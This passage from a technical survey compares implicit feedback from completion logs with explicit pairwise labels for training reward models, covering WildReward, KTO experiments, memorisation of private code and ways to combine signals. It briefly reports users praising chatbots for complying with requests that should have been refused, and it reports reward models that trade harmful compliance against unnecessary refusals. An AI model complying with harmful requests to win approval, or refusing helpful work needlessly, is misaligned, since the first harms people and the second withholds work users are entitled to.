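WildReward did best on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style. It was further behind on RewardBench. It was better than the models trained on pairs at separating well-received from badly received answers across different conversations, which would be expected if pairwise training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores. But that test favoured WildReward, because the test's labels came from the same process as WildReward's training data. The rival models also used different base models and different data, so the table can't show which kind of label is better.

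Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less successful with similar chat logs. They used KTO to train two language models directly on positive and negative follow-ups. This improved Mistral-7B on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. But Vicuna-7B hardly changed on MT-Bench, and its score on WildBench, a harder set drawn from real requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one source of feedback and to 24.3 with the other.

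When Liu and colleagues checked their classifier against complete human annotations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Even accurately labelled praise was sometimes harmful, because users thanked the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. WildReward used a stronger classifier, discarded doubtful cases and trained a reward model instead of the chatbot itself. Any of these differences could explain its better results.

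Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of the feedback. If a user complained that an answer lacked detail, a stronger language model used the complaint to rewrite the answer, and the smaller model learned from the rewrite. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored higher when trained on these rewrites than on answers written without the complaint (6.68 against 6.53, and 6.86 against 6.38), but it did worse on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already specific, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

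None of these studies collected both kinds of label from the same users on the same budget. Copilot Arena comes closest to being able to, since its interface could show some programmers one completion and others two. A fair test would give both groups the same number of working hours, train the same reward model separately on each group's labels, and score both versions on suggestions that programmers had reviewed at the end of a session. It would also have to count the time programmers lost reading second completions. Until someone runs such a test, the main arguments are that implicit labels are more plentiful and that pairwise labels cancel out factors that affect both completions equally.

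### What the model might repeat

Completion logs can contain private code, so it matters whether a model trained on them will reproduce that code. Pappu and colleagues tested this with several thousand Python programs that another language model had written for the test. They counted a program as memorised if the trained model, given the beginning, continued it almost exactly and a model that had never seen the program did not.

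| How the examples entered training | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Direct preference training, 2 billion parameters | 18.2% |
| Direct preference training, 7 billion parameters | 19.5% |

Direct preference training here means identity preference optimisation, a method related to DPO. The difference probably arises because a reward model gives the language model only a score, while the direct methods train it on the examples themselves.

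The researchers used a different family of models for direct preference training, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable with the first two. The pattern also varied with the data. For invented file paths containing people's names, models repeated the path in 50% of cases after fine-tuning, 0.6% after direct preference training, and none after training with a reward model.

Pappu and colleagues' reward model learned from single labelled completions, but one trained on pairs would presumably protect the code in the same way. KTO doesn't protect it, because it trains the language model on the logged text. A reward model also can't undo earlier exposure. After reinforcement learning, a model could still reproduce 43–47% of the 319 programs it had memorised during fine-tuning, so a team would have to keep private code out of both stages.

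### Combining many silent labels with a few explicit ones

A team with millions of log entries and a small budget for comparisons can train one model on both. The model outputs a quality score r and a response probability c. The comparisons are used to train r with the Bradley-Terry loss. The log entries are used to train the product c·σ(r), which should match the accept probability, with binary cross-entropy. If the labellers read both suggestions, the comparisons provide information about preference that doesn't depend on users' attention.

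Even a few pairs can rule out some of the wrong solutions that fit a log. Every row in this table gives accept probabilities of 0.40 for the one-line completion and 0.28 for the ten-line function, so all the rows fit the log equally well. The last column assumes that careful labellers choose according to the odds that a user would want each suggestion.

| q for line and function | c for line and function | Function's share of comparisons |
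|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.70 | 14% |
| 0.60 and 0.78 | 0.67 and 0.36 | 70% |

If labellers choose the function in 70% of 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which rules out the second row. No number of comparisons would distinguish the first row from the third, because pairs determine the order of preferences but not their level. To measure the level, the team would need yes-or-no answers from an end-of-session audit. Either kind of explicit label would break ImplicitRM's symmetry between preference and attention, described earlier.

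The two datasets are hard to combine because they differ so much in size. With a million silent labels and 1,000 explicit ones, each explicit label would need 250 times the weight of a silent one to make up a fifth of the total. A large network could memorise 1,000 examples weighted that heavily. It is probably safer to train the network on the log and use the explicit labels to fit only a few numbers, such as one correction for each range of suggestion lengths. The team should also keep some explicit labels out of training to check whether the corrections helped.

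In WildReward, Peng and colleagues used a language model to find cases in which a user had complained about a chatbot's justified refusal, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final dataset. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90% of the time, compared with 29% without them. But it preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal only 72% of the time, down from 97%. An autocomplete team that corrected only the labels on long functions could overcorrect in the same way, so it would need to check short suggestions as well.

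The table summarises what each signal can contribute to a completion system.

| Signal | Cost | Volume | Main bias | What it identifies | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts and silent rejections | Logging only | Very high | Unread suggestions count as unwanted | Accept probability, p | Deciding when to show a suggestion |
| Explicit rejections | Logging only | Low | People press Escape for other reasons | Suggestions that users cleared away | Measuring annoyance |
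| Pairs built from logs | Logging and matching | High | Some suggestions get more attention | Usually the order of p, not of q | Ranking items in a list |
| Users' choices between two completions | A second completion and a longer wait | Low | Users favour the top one | Order within one situation | Comparing language models |
| Paid comparisons | High | Low | Labellers don't know the programmer's goal | Order of q, if they read both | Correcting the order of different kinds of suggestion |
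| End-of-session audits | A few minutes of users' time | Very low | Users may misremember what they wanted | Level of q | Estimating c and testing other methods |
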